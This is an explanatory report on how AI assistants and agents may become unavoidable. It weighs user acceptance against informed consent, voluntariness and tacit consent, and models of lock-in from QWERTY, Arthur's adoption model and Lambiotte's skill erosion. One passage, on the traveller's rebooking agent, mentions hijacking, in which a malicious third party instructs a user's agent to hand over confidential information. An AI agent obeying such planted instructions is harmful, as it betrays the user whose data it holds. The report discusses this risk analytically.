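# When AI Assistants Become Unavoidable: Dependence, Lock-in and Consent

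## What consent requires, and when a technology stops being optional

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for a user, such as sending messages, buying things or changing files, with limited supervision. An AI assistant is the consumer product through which people use AI, including agents. Some assistants only answer questions, while others also act. Before an agent can act, the user must give it access to their accounts, which they do with a click or a tap. For example, when an airline cancels a traveller's flight, her assistant offers to rebook it. She sees a request for permission to read her email and charge her bank card, and she presses "Allow".

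That press alone doesn't show what she understood or whether she had an alternative. She may have read the screen and weighed the chance that the agent would buy the wrong ticket, or she may have read nothing. She may have wanted to speak to a person but found that the airline had closed its telephone desk. *Acceptance* is the outward act of agreeing or carrying on, regardless of what the person understood or could have refused. *Informed consent* is permission that someone gives voluntarily, with adequate information and understanding, while able to refuse and to withdraw. A company can count acceptances, but it can't tell how many amount to informed consent without knowing what the users knew and what else they could have done.

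The idea that people would one day be unable to refuse agents goes back at least to 1995, when *Wired* published an interview with Pattie Maes, who studied software agents at the MIT Media Lab. "I'm convinced we won't be able to live without them," she said, in an extract kept in Elon University's collection of early predictions about the internet. In another extract in the collection, her reason is that the online world was becoming too complex for people to deal with, and that better interfaces would not solve the problem. She did not argue that anyone would force agents on the public. *AI Agents Are Here. How Much Should We Let Them Do?*, a later *Wired* article by Rogers, recounts that Maes also expected people to ask who was responsible when an agent bought something its user did not want.

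Whether her forecast has come true depends on what counts as an agent. One of her examples was a program that picks out news articles, and anyone who reads a recommendation feed or relies on a spam filter already uses something similar. The forecast has not yet come true for agents that send messages and spend money, because most people can do without them.

### How refusing becomes expensive

In this report, a technology is unavoidable when people are legally free to refuse it but refusing is a greater burden than most of them can reasonably bear. This excludes technologies that the law requires, which are compulsory, and technologies that people would merely be sorry to lose. A technology can become unavoidable in three main ways, all of which can happen at once.

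One way a technology stops being optional is through infrastructure. People arrange places, services and procedures around it until daily life is hard without it, as American planners and builders did with the car. A single person who refuses to use it then bears all the disadvantages of refusing, without changing the arrangement. Under Maes's forecast, the same would happen if companies and their customers came to deal with each other at a volume that only software can manage. A person without the software would fall behind, even though nobody had told her to buy it.

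Another is the default, meaning what happens if the user does nothing. The debate over defaults in medicine is decades old. Some health systems take organs from the dead, or test incoming patients for HIV, unless the person has objected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* recounts defenders' view that such policies respect patients as long as opting out remains easy. Critics answer that silence expresses consent only where a convention makes it do so. A patient who watches a nurse approach with a syringe and does not protest has consented, because both of them know what her silence means. But a phone owner who has never opened the settings menu may not know that there was anything to protest against. A default alone does not make a technology unavoidable, but it comes close when the opt-out is hard to find, covers only some of the product's functions, or disappears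 with the next update.

The last route is the decline of alternatives. Customers drift to the new product, the old one loses revenue and skilled staff, and eventually its owner closes it. This can happen without anyone intending it. In *Autonomy and Options*, the philosopher Steven Wall describes a man who has organised his life around family farming and whom the market then drives out of business. He has lost that option even if every buyer and competitor behaved decently.

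*Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?*, a June 2026 essay by the ethicist Odia Kane for the research institute Data & Society, deals mainly with data collection. As remedies, people usually propose that companies collect little data and let users switch settings off, or that users abstain from the product altogether. Kane calls both "false or incongruent choices". A person may turn off location tracking in a social media app while a rideshare app keeps it on, and a company can fill the gap by combining data from different sources. A person who gives up her smartphone to protect her data also loses much of her contact with her community.

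Kane argues from examples and does not measure how many people have tried to opt out or what they lost by trying. Her most persuasive example is the smartphone, which is much closer to being unavoidable than AI agents are. She recognises that some still refuse, mentioning people who carry "analog bags" of offline activities, white-collar workers who resist AI at work, and rideshare drivers in California who have begun to organise against self-driving cars. Unlike the others, the drivers are resisting other people's use of a technology, so no setting or personal choice to abstain could protect them from it.

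### Where the conditions of informed consent come from

For most of medical history, doctors practised without informed consent. The version of the Hippocratic Oath quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy instructs the physician to "conceal most things from the patient". The modern standard grew out of abuses in research. The trials of German doctors who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners produced *The Nuremberg Code* (1947), whose opening sentence makes the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential". The subject must also be "so situated as to be able to exercise free power of choice". This requirement concerns the circumstances in which a person signs rather than the signature itself.

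In 1974, the US Congress set up a national commission on research ethics. Its 1979 *Belmont Report* divides consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness. Researchers should disclose the procedure, its purposes, its risks and expected benefits, any alternative treatments, and the subject's freedom to ask questions and to withdraw at any time. They must also find out whether the subject has understood, with a test if necessary, and this duty grows with the risk. Consent is voluntary when it is free from coercion, which the report defines as an intentional threat of harm, and from undue influence, such as an excessive reward. If withdrawal is counted separately, consent has four conditions: disclosure, understanding, voluntariness, and the ability to withdraw.

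The traveller's tap does badly by these standards. The screen disclosed what the agent would have access to, but probably not what could go wrong. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Margaret Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes one such risk, hijacking, in which a malicious third party instructs someone's agent to hand over confidential information. Few people would guess that from the words "read your email", and nobody checked what she had understood. She can withdraw consent by cutting off the agent's access, but she cannot recall a message it has already sent.

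Consent is also difficult when the product is well designed. A person consents to an act *under a description*, such as a particular operation by a particular surgeon. Bioethicists distrust general consent, in which a patient agrees to whatever the doctor thinks best, though they accept that consent can be only so specific. Permission for an AI agent is closer to general consent. The user approves a goal and a set of powers, and the agent works out the steps afterwards. The product appeals to users because they do not have to specify those steps themselves.

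The medical standard of consent may not be the right one for AI assistants, since most sales require less. A shop need not check that its customers understand a toaster. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most commercial transactions carry no legal duty to disclose everything relevant, and that a person who has agreed to sell a car cannot withdraw her consent, whereas a patient can. This may be because fairness matters more than well-considered choice in commerce, or because people have a right to be spared exhausting disclosures. The standard also varies within medicine, where nobody expects a signed form before a routine blood test. Stricter consent procedures become more appropriate as an intervention becomes riskier, more private and more consequential, and as the practitioner has more conflicts of interest and less supervision. By these criteria, an agent with access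 to years of correspondence and a bank card should require much stricter consent than a toaster or an agent that suggests recipes.

Philosophers also disagree about whether valid consent requires understanding. People commonly accept terms and conditions they have not read, which Kane observes is well documented. On one view their consent fails, because they authorised something they did not grasp. On another it stands, provided that the other party gave them a fair opportunity to find out and did not deceive them. The second view is easier for software companies to satisfy. But the opportunity has to be one that an ordinary person could use, and consent forms in research are often so long that they leave participants under-informed.

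### When a choice is voluntary

Of the conditions for consent, an unavoidable technology most directly threatens voluntariness. The *Belmont Report* gives least help with this condition, because when a telephone desk closes for lack of callers, nobody has threatened or bribed the people who relied on it.

The view most favourable to companies comes from the American libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he argued that when other people's actions narrow my options, my choice among what remains is still voluntary if those people acted within their rights. He imagined twenty-six men and twenty-six women who all agree on how desirable each member of the other sex is. The most desired pair marry, then the next, and so on, until the last man and the last woman can marry only each other or nobody. Each might have preferred any of twenty-five other people,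 but those people had a right to marry someone else, so if the last two marry, they do so voluntarily. Nozick applied the same reasoning to a worker who must take a bad job or starve.

Serena Olsaretti (1998), in *Freedom, Force and Choice*, objected that this definition is moralised. We must settle who had a right to do what before we can tell whether the worker chose voluntarily, so the voluntariness of market exchanges cannot be independent evidence that the market is just. On her own account, a choice is non-voluntary if the person makes it *because* she has no acceptable alternative, where an objective standard of well-being determines what is acceptable.

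Two of Olsaretti's examples, which Colburn (2008) retells in *The Concept of Voluntariness*, show how voluntariness differs from freedom. Daisy lives in a city in the middle of a desert. She is free to leave, but she stays non-voluntarily, because she would die on the way. Wendy lives in a city surrounded by a fence she cannot cross. She is not free to leave, but she stays voluntarily, because she likes the city and would stay anyway. Any technology, however unavoidable, can have users like Wendy, and counting users does not distinguish them from users like Daisy.

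On Colburn's account, whether a choice is voluntary depends on the person's reasons, and therefore on her beliefs. A bank manager who opens the safe because she wrongly thinks the robber's gun is loaded acts non-voluntarily, even though she could have refused. Similarly, a customer who uses a company's AI agent because she believes it is the only way to reach the company does not choose it voluntarily, even if there is a telephone number three menus down. Poor disclosure can therefore undermine voluntariness as well as understanding. Colburn counts an alternative as unacceptable only if it involves a loss that it would be unreasonable to expect someone to bear, and a much better option does not make the others unacceptable. So people who use agents because they are far more convenient do so voluntarily, even if they would think it foolish to refuse.

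In a reply to Colburn, Olsaretti accepted his point about beliefs but rejected his claim that options can be unacceptable only because they harm a person's well-being, not because of their moral character. Olsaretti also finds the same defect in the choices of a man who hands his money to a gunman and a worker who takes any wage to avoid severe hardship. The libertarian economist Anthony de Jasay objects more sharply, in Econlib's *Trying the Free Market. Part II. Unacceptable*, that on this view people can be forced without anyone forcing them.

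He has described the view correctly, but whether what he describes is a fault depends on the question. Whether there was a gunman matters a great deal when we are deciding whom to blame, but hardly at all when we are asking what we can infer about a person's wishes from her acceptance.

A harder case for Olsaretti is a rich patient who will die unless she takes a drug with horrible side effects. She has no decent alternative, yet nobody thinks her doctor must withhold the drug because her consent is invalid. One solution is to say that consent fails only when the offer itself unfairly removes the person's other options, as the gunman's does but the doctor's does not. For AI, it therefore matters who removed the alternatives. A developer that sells an agent to people whose bank has shut its branches is in something like the doctor's position. A bank that shuts its branches and then presents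 its own agent as the customers' free choice is closer to the gunman, although it was entitled to close them. The same literature suggests a remedy. Researchers can make the decision to join a trial more voluntary by giving poor patients a life-saving drug whether or not they join. Similarly, a company that keeps its telephone desk open gives its customers' acceptance of the agent more weight.

The legal and political philosopher Joseph Raz was concerned with whole lives more than with single choices. *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics* (Davradou and Wood, 2000) lists his three conditions for personal autonomy as appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence. Raz gives the example of a man who has fallen into a pit. No one pushed him, and he can still decide when to eat and sleep, but he has no choices that would let him shape his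 life. On this view, losing one telephone desk is trivial, but losing every way to bank, travel and see a doctor without an AI agent would not be, even if a person could have borne each loss on its own.

Wall extends Raz's idea by arguing that what counts as adequate depends on the commitments a person has already made, so rapid change can take away options that a particular person needs even while it increases options in general. But Wall separates an *interest* in keeping an option from a *claim* to it. The family farmer has an interest in keeping his farm going, but whether other people must pay for that is a separate question, and the answer may be no. The same applies to someone who wants to go on dealing with human clerks.

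### Carrying on as consent

Many people never accept a technology at any particular moment but simply keep using it. Political philosophers know this as tacit consent, the doctrine that a person who goes on living in a country has thereby agreed to its government. In his 1748 essay *Of the Original Contract*, Hume replied that a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages has no free choice to leave. Saying that the peasant consents, Hume argued, is like saying that a man carried onto a ship asleep consents to the captain's authority by staying aboard, though he "must leap into the ocean, and perish, the moment he leaves her".

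Hume's image of drowning is too extreme for AI assistants, since going without one is not fatal, but two other points in his essay are at least as useful. He thought people could tacitly consent only if they believed they had a choice, and that the truest case was a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its laws. The early adopter of a new product is in a similar position. People who grow up after everyone has adopted it are more like native subjects, so their continued use is much weaker evidence of consent. Hume also concluded that governments' authority must usually rest on something other than consent, not that governments were illegitimate. Defenders of a technology that nobody can refuse can likewise argue that it is useful, safe and well regulated, but they cannot cite its use as proof that people agreed to it.

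### Authorising a risk and controlling it

Consent is about whether a person authorised a risk. Oversight is a person's actual ability to notice, stop or correct what an AI agent does. People discussing AI safety often confuse the two, because a single button can appear to provide both.

Mitchell and colleagues, who worked at the AI company Hugging Face, describe a scale on which control passes from people to software. In the simplest systems, a model produces text that has no effect on what the program does next. At the next level the model chooses between paths, and at the one after that it decides how to carry out functions that a human has selected. With a multi-step agent, humans determine which functions exist, and the system decides which to use, when and how. At the top, an agent writes and runs new code, and they consider the system alone to be in control. They conclude that risks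 to people grow as users cede control, and they oppose building agents of this last kind. Their evidence is a review of research and product descriptions and doesn't include a count of actual harms. They also find that some benefits, such as help for disabled users, grow with autonomy. On this scale, the traveller's agent is a multi-step one. When she pressed "Allow", she set the limits of what it could do and let it choose its actions within them.

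A person can consent to a risk without having control over it. Suppose a traveller has read a clear account of an AI agent's risks, could use a working telephone desk instead, and chooses the agent because she wants to go to bed. By morning it has bought a ticket to the wrong city. She authorised the risk but had no control over it, much as a patient under anaesthetic has authorised an operation she cannot interrupt. Conversely, an office worker whose employer installs an agent may be able to inspect and reverse everything it does without ever having agreed to work with it.

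Patients can withdraw their consent, which suggests that medical consent is partly a form of continuing control. A user who cannot tell what her agent is doing will not know when to withdraw hers. In 1995, in an extract at Elon University, Maes advised setting an agent's autonomy according to how serious a mistake would be in the particular task. That is sensible, but users must be able to judge this. When Rogers spoke to her again, Maes complained that engineers were neglecting the human side of the design, and that misplaced confidence led people to trust AI-generated answers when they should not.

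Four questions therefore apply to any technology that people are said to have accepted. What happened to the alternatives, and did they fail on their merits or because somebody withdrew them? Did the user make the choice, or did a parent, employer, manufacturer or town planner make it for her? What did people know about the risks before they committed themselves? What did they have to spend or give up to refuse, in time, skill, work and company as well as money? The answers can change while the technology stays the same, so it also matters when a person accepted. An airline can learn something about a customer's preferences if she chose the agent while the telephone desk was still open, but if she chose it a year after the desk closed, the airline may learn only that she needed to fly.

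## Keyboards and lost skills: two models of lock-in

When an airline closes its telephone desk, it deliberately removes an option on a specific date. Economists have studied a slower process in which nobody removes anything. People make a series of sensible choices that together produce lock-in, a state in which they keep using a technology because they would lose too much by switching, even if an alternative would be better. The switching cost is what a user would lose by changing, in money, time, data or skill.

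The standard example of lock-in is the typewriter keyboard. Economists have argued about it for decades, and researchers who model dependence on AI now borrow the theory developed around it.

### How QWERTY won

In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, the economic historian Paul David (1985) asked why the top row of a computer keyboard still begins with QWERTY. In the 1860s Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, built a machine whose typebars struck the paper from below, out of the typist's sight. If she hit two keys in quick succession, the bars could clash and stick, and she would find out only when she raised the carriage and saw the same letter printed over and over. Sholes spent six years rearranging an alphabetical keyboard by trial and error to reduce the clashes. Remington, the arms maker, took over production in 1873, and its mechanics moved the R to the top row so that a salesman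 could impress customers by typing TYPE WRITER using only that row. *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011) concludes that the layout was about as good a solution as its designers could have found in 1873 to a serious but temporary problem.

QWERTY's early lead was tiny. The typewriter cost $125, and at the start of the 1880s there can't have been many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. Rival manufacturers soon built typewriters without typebars, which removed the reason for the layout. Two of them, Hammond and Blickensderfer, sold machines with an "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70 percent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of typewriters without typebars began to offer QWERTY as well.

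David attributes the lock-in to touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and which its pioneers developed on the Remington. Once typists worked from memory, a typewriter was worth little to an employer without someone who knew its layout. Employers therefore bought the layout that most typists knew, which gave new typists a reason to learn it. This is a case of increasing returns, in which a technology becomes more worth choosing as more people choose it. Manufacturers could rearrange their keys cheaply, but typists could not easily change their habits, so manufacturers adopted the layout typists already knew. Employers also had little reason to pay for retraining, since a typist could take her new skill to a competitor.

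Nobody coerced anyone into using QWERTY. A woman who learned it in 1900 did so voluntarily by most of the standards philosophers have proposed, but her choice reflected which machines offices had and is very little evidence of which keyboard she would have preferred.

### Arthur's arithmetic

The economist W. Brian Arthur turned the idea into a general model, first in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), and then in a much-cited article, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Two technologies, A and B, compete for people who arrive one at a time, in random order. Each newcomer picks one and keeps it. Half of them have a natural preference for A and half for B. For someone who prefers B, the payoffs are:

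Payoff from A = a + g × (number of people who have already chosen A)

Payoff from B = b + g × (number of people who have already chosen B)

Here a and b are what each technology would be worth to her if nobody else had it, with b larger than a, and g is what each earlier adopter adds. She picks A, against her own taste, when the top line exceeds the bottom one. Rearranging gives the condition for lock-in:

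A's lead over B, in adopters > (b − a) ÷ g

Suppose someone prefers B to A by 10 units, and each earlier adopter of an option adds 0.5 units to its value. She will choose A once it leads by more than 20 adopters, because that lead adds more than 10 units to A's value. Her choice lengthens the lead, so the next person who prefers B has even more reason to choose A. People who prefer A have no reason to switch, so from then on everyone chooses A.

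Before that point the lead rises or falls by one with each arrival, like a running score of coin tosses. If both camps need the same lead to change their minds, the contest ends when one technology is 21 ahead, and it is certain to end if newcomers keep arriving. By the mathematics of coin tossing, a lead of seven gives A a two-in-three chance of winning. Arthur calls the causes of such leads "small events", meaning anything the observer doesn't know, such as the order in which people arrive.

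The result also becomes harder to reverse over time, as A's lead grows. When A leads by 21, a subsidy of slightly more than half a unit would persuade the next person who prefers B to choose it, but by the time A leads by 100, the subsidy would have to exceed 40 units. Arthur suggested that road and rail freight might compete in this way, and similar feedback appears in the history of the car.

The model simplifies by assuming that people know exactly what each technology offers when they choose, can't wait, and ignore what later adopters will do. It also assumes that nobody owns A or B, so no company can cut its price to gain an early lead, as a company selling an AI assistant can. If the gains from extra adopters run out, both technologies may survive. But Arthur found that the tendency to lock in can get stronger when people form rational expectations about what others will choose.

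In this model, B is worth as much after A has won as it was before, because its payoff depends only on its own adopters. Someone who prefers B but adopts A does so because A offers her a better deal. On Colburn's account, her choice is voluntary, because a much better option does not make the others unacceptable. But after lock-in, people who love A and people who merely put up with it make the same choice, so the number of adopters no longer shows how many there are of each.

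### Was it the wrong keyboard?

Besides arguing that history had picked the winner, David wrote that competition had driven the industry into standardising on "the wrong system". The supposedly better system was the layout that August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, patented in the 1930s. According to wartime US Navy experiments, its gains in speed would repay the cost of retraining typists within ten days. Arthur also called QWERTY "manifestly inefficient" for touch typing and repeated a report that Dvorak's layout was 35 percent faster.

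*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. In *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996), Liebowitz and Margolis describe how they got the Navy's report on a retraining experiment from Dvorak enthusiasts after several national libraries had failed to produce it. In the experiment, 14 typists retrained on Dvorak's keyboard and went from 32 to 56 words a minute after 83 hours, a gain of 75 percent. A comparison group of 18 retrained on QWERTY and gained 28 percent from a start of 29 words a minute. But the Navy measured the two gains differently. It compared the first test with the last for the Dvorak group, and the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four for the QWERTY group. Averaging the first four tests was enough to cut the QWERTY group's measured improvement by almost half. Dvorak held the patent on his keyboard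 and was the Navy's leading expert on such studies during the war. According to a later researcher, he ran the experiment himself.

That researcher, Earle Strong, carried out a more careful trial for the US government in the 1950s. Ten typists took well over 25 days, at four hours a day, to match their old speeds on the new layout. They then kept training alongside ten QWERTY typists of equal skill, who improved faster. Strong concluded that retraining would never pay for itself.

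This refutes the ten-day claim but is weaker evidence about which layout is better. The trial had only ten typists in each group, and it tested whether existing typists should switch, not which layout a beginner should learn. The ergonomic studies that Reason summarises come closer to answering the second question, and they put Dvorak's advantage at a few percentage points or nothing. Liebowitz and Margolis also point out that a computer user can convert a keyboard to Dvorak at essentially no cost, "not counting retraining", and that hardly anyone does. But David thought the need to retrain was what had held the standard in place.

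Liebowitz and Margolis also argue that even if QWERTY were worse, that alone wouldn't make it a market failure. *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* distinguishes three cases that the phrase "path dependence" runs together. In the first, history settles which of several equally good standards prevails, such as driving on the left or the right. In the second, people come to regret a choice, although nobody could have known better when they made it. Liebowitz and Margolis count neither as inefficient. In the third, people knew or could have known of a better outcome and had a feasible way to reach it, but didn't take it. On their view, only this third case is a market failure, and a switch isn't feasible in the relevant sense if coordinating it would cost more than it is worth.

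David's reply to his critics, *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, argues that path dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for market failure, which concedes much of what they wanted. Some experimental evidence also supports the critics. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) recounts a 2009 study in which Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for laboratory markets that stayed with an inferior product and found none. They concluded that the danger "lies more in the minds of theorists". But a laboratory session is too short to reproduce the effect of years of practice with an inferior product.

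David's account of how typists, employers and manufacturers came to agree on one layout survives the criticism, and so does Arthur's theorem, which is mathematical and doesn't depend on the history of typewriters. But the criticism does defeat the claim that QWERTY shows markets choosing badly. Anyone who says that people are stuck with an inferior AI assistant will therefore have to show that a better one exists, because citing QWERTY is not enough. Whether users consented is a separate question from whether the market was efficient, since a typist who needed a job in 1900 had to learn QWERTY however good or bad the layout was.

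### When the user gets worse at managing without it

Typists kept the skill they had learned. With AI, the skill at risk is the one that would let a person go back. The mathematician Renaud Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, models a population in which each person does a task either alone or with AI. Each has an independent skill, s, between 0 (none) and 1 (expert). The payoffs are:

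Working without AI = s

Working with AI = b − c × x

The benefit of AI is b, and x is the share of people using it. The term c × x is the value AI-assisted work loses as everyone's work starts to look alike. Lambiotte sets this term to zero for the main results, so AI-assisted work earns the full b.

Skill changes with use:

While working without AI: ds/dt = λₕ × (1 − s)

While working with AI: ds/dt = −λₐ × s

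The symbol ds/dt is the rate at which skill changes. In each period, practice closes a fixed proportion of the remaining gap to expertise, and reliance on AI removes a fixed proportion of the remaining skill. The relearning rate is λₕ and the forgetting rate is λₐ. In the main case, both are one fifth of the rate at which people reconsider whether to use AI. If people reconsider about once a week, an expert who starts relying on AI has 37 percent of her skill left after five weeks, and someone with no skill who stops using AI regains 63 percent of expert skill in the same time.

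When a person reconsiders, she looks at a randomly chosen peer. If the peer works the other way, she copies that peer with this probability:

½ + (β ÷ 2) × (peer's payoff − her own payoff)

With β at 0.8, the value in the paper, she has a 70 percent chance of copying a peer who earns 0.5 more than she does and a 30 percent chance of copying one who earns 0.5 less. She sees only what the peer earns today. An AI user who admires a skilled colleague and gives up AI does not acquire the colleague's skill and has only what remains of her own.

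In a population of experts who each earn 1, a lone AI user earns b, so AI spreads only if b is greater than 1. Returning to independent work is harder. In a population that has relied on AI until its skills are gone, a person who stops using it (a "holdout") starts with a payoff near zero. Her skill grows while she works without AI, but she may go back to it at any time. For independent work to spread, she must win over more than one AI user, on average, before she goes back. Lambiotte shows that this requires her skill, averaged over the whole time she holds out, to exceed b.

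The calculation is simple when payoffs hardly influence whom people copy. If people reconsider weekly, a holdout then gives up at a rate of 0.5 a week, so she lasts two weeks on average, and she relearns at a rate of 0.2 a week. Her average skill is 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.5), or about 0.29. When payoffs do matter, the least skilled holdouts give up soonest, which raises the average to 0.32. So with β at 0.8 and ρ at 0.4 (ρ is twice the rate at which skill adapts, divided by the rate of reconsidering), experts take up AI when its benefit rises above 1, but a dependent population abandons it only when the benefit falls below about 0.32. Between these two thresholds, either state can last. At a benefit of 0.6, for example, a dependent population stays dependent, although everyone in it earns 0.6 and could earn 1 with their skills restored.

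The speed of forgetting does not appear in that calculation, which is surprising in a model about lost skills. By the time everybody depends on AI, their skill has gone, and it makes no difference to a holdout whether she lost it in a month or a year. She starts from zero, so the outcome depends on how much skill she can regain before she loses patience. Doubling the speed of relearning raises the return threshold from 0.32 to 0.49, while quadrupling the speed of forgetting does not change it.

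The faster people lose unused skills, the more easily a population slides into dependence. At a benefit of 0.6, once skills have adjusted to behaviour, the tipping point lies at 71 percent adoption if skills fade slowly and at 48 percent if they fade four times as fast. The outcome also depends on who still has the skills. Lambiotte started several simulated populations with 70 percent of people using AI and the same average skill. Some returned to independent work, and others ended with everybody using AI. Populations returned when a large share of non-users were skilled. By the paper's estimate, a unit of skill held by a non-user counts for about three times as much as one held by a user, whose skill is fading.

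In Lambiotte's model, a temporary rise in the benefit of AI can leave most people dependent on it after the benefit falls back, and this is the result that bears most directly on consent. Lambiotte begins with a mostly expert population and a benefit of 0.6, at which few people use AI, and has people choose at random two percent of the time to represent a little experimentation. The benefit then jumps to 1.2, as it might during a period of low prices, and later drops back to 0.6. Lambiotte counted a population as locked in if most of its members were still using AI 400 time units after the drop. None of the 20 simulated populations were locked in after a jump lasting 15 units, 30 percent were after 16, and all were after 17. If people reconsider weekly, 16 units is a promotion of about 16 weeks, and 400 units is nearly eight years.

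Everyone in the simulation has a good reason to start using AI, because it yields more than expert work during those weeks. When a person accepts it, her alternative is worth 1. A few months later, that alternative is worth almost nothing, and a notice that the price will go up would not have warned her of this. Informed consent requires that a person be able to withdraw, but here she gradually loses the means to do so even though she keeps the formal right.

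### What the result depends on

The weeks are illustrative, because Lambiotte did not fit the model to any data. For many skills the rates look much too fast. A translator who used AI for five weeks would probably not lose nearly two thirds of her ability, and if a skill fades over years, the promotion would have to last far longer to produce the same trap. Losing some skills hardly matters. The traveller whose agent rebooks her flights may forget how the airline's website works, but she could relearn it in an afternoon.

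The people in the model also don't plan ahead, and the result depends heavily on this. The skill equation implies that if someone who had lost all her skill and earned 0.6 with AI stopped using it, she would earn less than before for about four and a half weeks and make up the whole loss after about eleven. After that she would be ahead, by about 0.3 a week at first and eventually by almost 0.4. Someone who foresaw this and had some savings would stop. An employer or training company that expected to profit might also help her stop, which is how Liebowitz and Margolis expect markets to escape from bad standards. The trap therefore holds people who judge by what their colleagues earn now, or who cannot afford a month of lower earnings. There are many such people, but the model assumes this rather than showing it.

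Another assumption is that AI-assisted work brings the same benefit whatever the user's own skill. That is reasonable when people use a tool's output as it comes, but it fits poorly when they have to frame the problem or catch mistakes. Lambiotte tests a variant in which part of the user's skill carries over into AI-assisted work, along with some experimentation and a penalty for everyone using the same tools. The range of benefits over which both states can last is 0.24 wide when no skill carries over, 0.14 when a fifth does, and 0.05 when two fifths do. In this version, people who lose their skill also get less out of AI, so they have less reason to keep using it.

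That is reassuring about lock-in but less so about oversight. If the user's skill improves the work because she catches the agent's errors, more errors will get through as her skill fades. She will be drawn back to independent work only if she can tell that the results have become worse, which takes some of the same skill.

### Costs that fall on other people

In Lambiotte's model, each person bears the loss of her own skill. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) covers losses that people impose on one another. Users can check AI output or delegate, accepting it with little scrutiny. Hila ranks the outcomes as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, though all would do better if nobody did. The best outcome for each user is to delegate while others check, followed by everyone checking, then everyone delegating,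 and last, checking alone. So everyone delegates, errors pass from one person's work into another's, and the shared standard of reliability falls.

Hila also rewrites Arthur's payoff for a person who joins the delegating majority:

Payoff = (quality of results ÷ effort) + r × (number of users)

The last term is Arthur's gain from doing what others do, where r is the gain per user. The new feature is that quality depends on the number of users and declines beyond some critical number, because mistakes spread and people become worse at spotting them. Suppose that effort is 2, r is 0.01, and quality falls from 10 to 6 as users increase from 100 to 500. Quality divided by effort drops from 5 to 3, but the gain from doing what others do rises from 1 to 5. The total therefore rises from 6 to 8, so delegating looks more attractive even though the work has become worse.

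But those users are better off by the equation's measure, so the equation alone does not produce a dilemma. The harm must come from the ranking of outcomes, or fall on people the equation leaves out, such as a patient whose doctor relies on an unchecked summary. Hila assumes the ranking and does not measure it. The person who keeps checking need not end up worst off if customers can recognise careful work and will pay for it. Hila allows for this, describing one possible outcome in which a persistent minority of careful users stops the slide, and another in which institutions impose audits and require people to record where their material came from.

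The two models suggest different remedies. Training that speeds up relearning would make Lambiotte's population more willing to return to working without AI, but it would not help Hila's careful user, who already has the skill and loses out by taking the time to use it. She needs other people to change as well. Parents deciding whether a teenager may use AI can be in a similar position. The careful user's acceptance of AI is also weak evidence that she is content with the standard of work around her, since refusing would not have improved it.

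### Evidence that people lose skills

Frigerio and colleagues' 2026 model, which Lambiotte credits with some of the same results, also has one lasting state of high skill and another of dependence. But both models start from the assumption that AI erodes skill, so neither the models nor their agreement is evidence that it does.

Some of the most direct evidence comes from medicine. In a 2025 study that Lambiotte cites, Budzyń and colleagues reported that experienced endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, lost skill after AI became a routine aid in colonoscopy. These doctors already had the skill, unlike students who never learn one because AI does the work for them. The study covered several medical centres, so the finding does not depend on the habits of one department. But it was observational, meaning the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without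 AI. Other changes at about the same time, such as in the number of examinations or the mix of patients, could have contributed to the decline.

A decline in unaided performance could reflect different kinds of loss. A doctor used to prompts from the software may look less carefully without them, but return to her old standard within a week. Or she may no longer recognise what she used to. A comparison of results before and after AI arrived would not distinguish between the two, but doctors would relearn at very different speeds in each case, and in Lambiotte's model that speed determines whether a population can go back at all. Colonoscopy also doesn't fit well with the assumption that skill makes no difference to AI-assisted work, because the doctor still handles the instrument and decides what to do about what she sees.

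Evidence from other fields points the same way, with similar gaps. Lambiotte cites research linking habitual satellite navigation to poorer spatial memory, even among expert drivers, and a study in which automating flight planning degraded the skills it replaced. Liu and colleagues found in a 2026 paper that AI assistance can help people with a task but leave them performing worse on their own afterwards. Lambiotte notes that research on earlier technologies has often measured how people learn or perform while using a tool, but more rarely whether they lose skills they already had. Testing the model would also require measuring how long people take to recover once the tool is gone.

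The old typing experiments offer a rough comparison. Strong's typists needed more than 100 hours to regain their former speed on a new layout, and their government employer paid for the time. A doctor returning to unaided colonoscopy may well need less time, because she would be reviving a skill she used to have rather than replacing one skill with another. Researchers could test this by switching off the AI in some of the clinics that rely on it and recording each week how the doctors do without it.

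## How the car became a necessity in the United States

The United States had about 8,000 registered motor vehicles in 1900 and more than 20 million by 1927. No law has ever required an ordinary adult to own one. Yet over about half a century, most of the country became car-dependent, meaning that everyday life requires a car because people have arranged places and services around driving.

The car's history differs from the keyboard's in that each new driver made the alternatives worse as well as making driving more worthwhile. In Arthur's model, the losing technology stays as good as it ever was. But people who walked or took the streetcar in 1955 usually could not get around as well as they had in 1915, because cars had made the street dangerous, shops had moved farther apart, and the streetcar had closed or came less often.

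### The people who wanted cars

Early buyers had good reasons to want a car. The 1920 census found cars on about three American farms in ten, but piped water in only about one farmhouse in ten. For a family living ten miles from town, a car brought the doctor, the market and the neighbours within reach, and nobody had yet rebuilt the countryside to require one. *The political economy of car dependence* (Mattioli, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) cites research showing that Canadians travelled much farther in the 1920s and 1930s than before, and that driving became a symbol of women's growing independence.

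Historians disagree about how much this demand explains what happened to cities. Norton (2007), in *Street Rivals*, describes both views. Scott Bottles, who studied Los Angeles, concluded that "the public decided" to make driving easier as an alternative to mass transit. Others, such as Clay McShane, emphasise motoring groups and city planners, who wanted to rebuild cities around the car whatever most residents thought.

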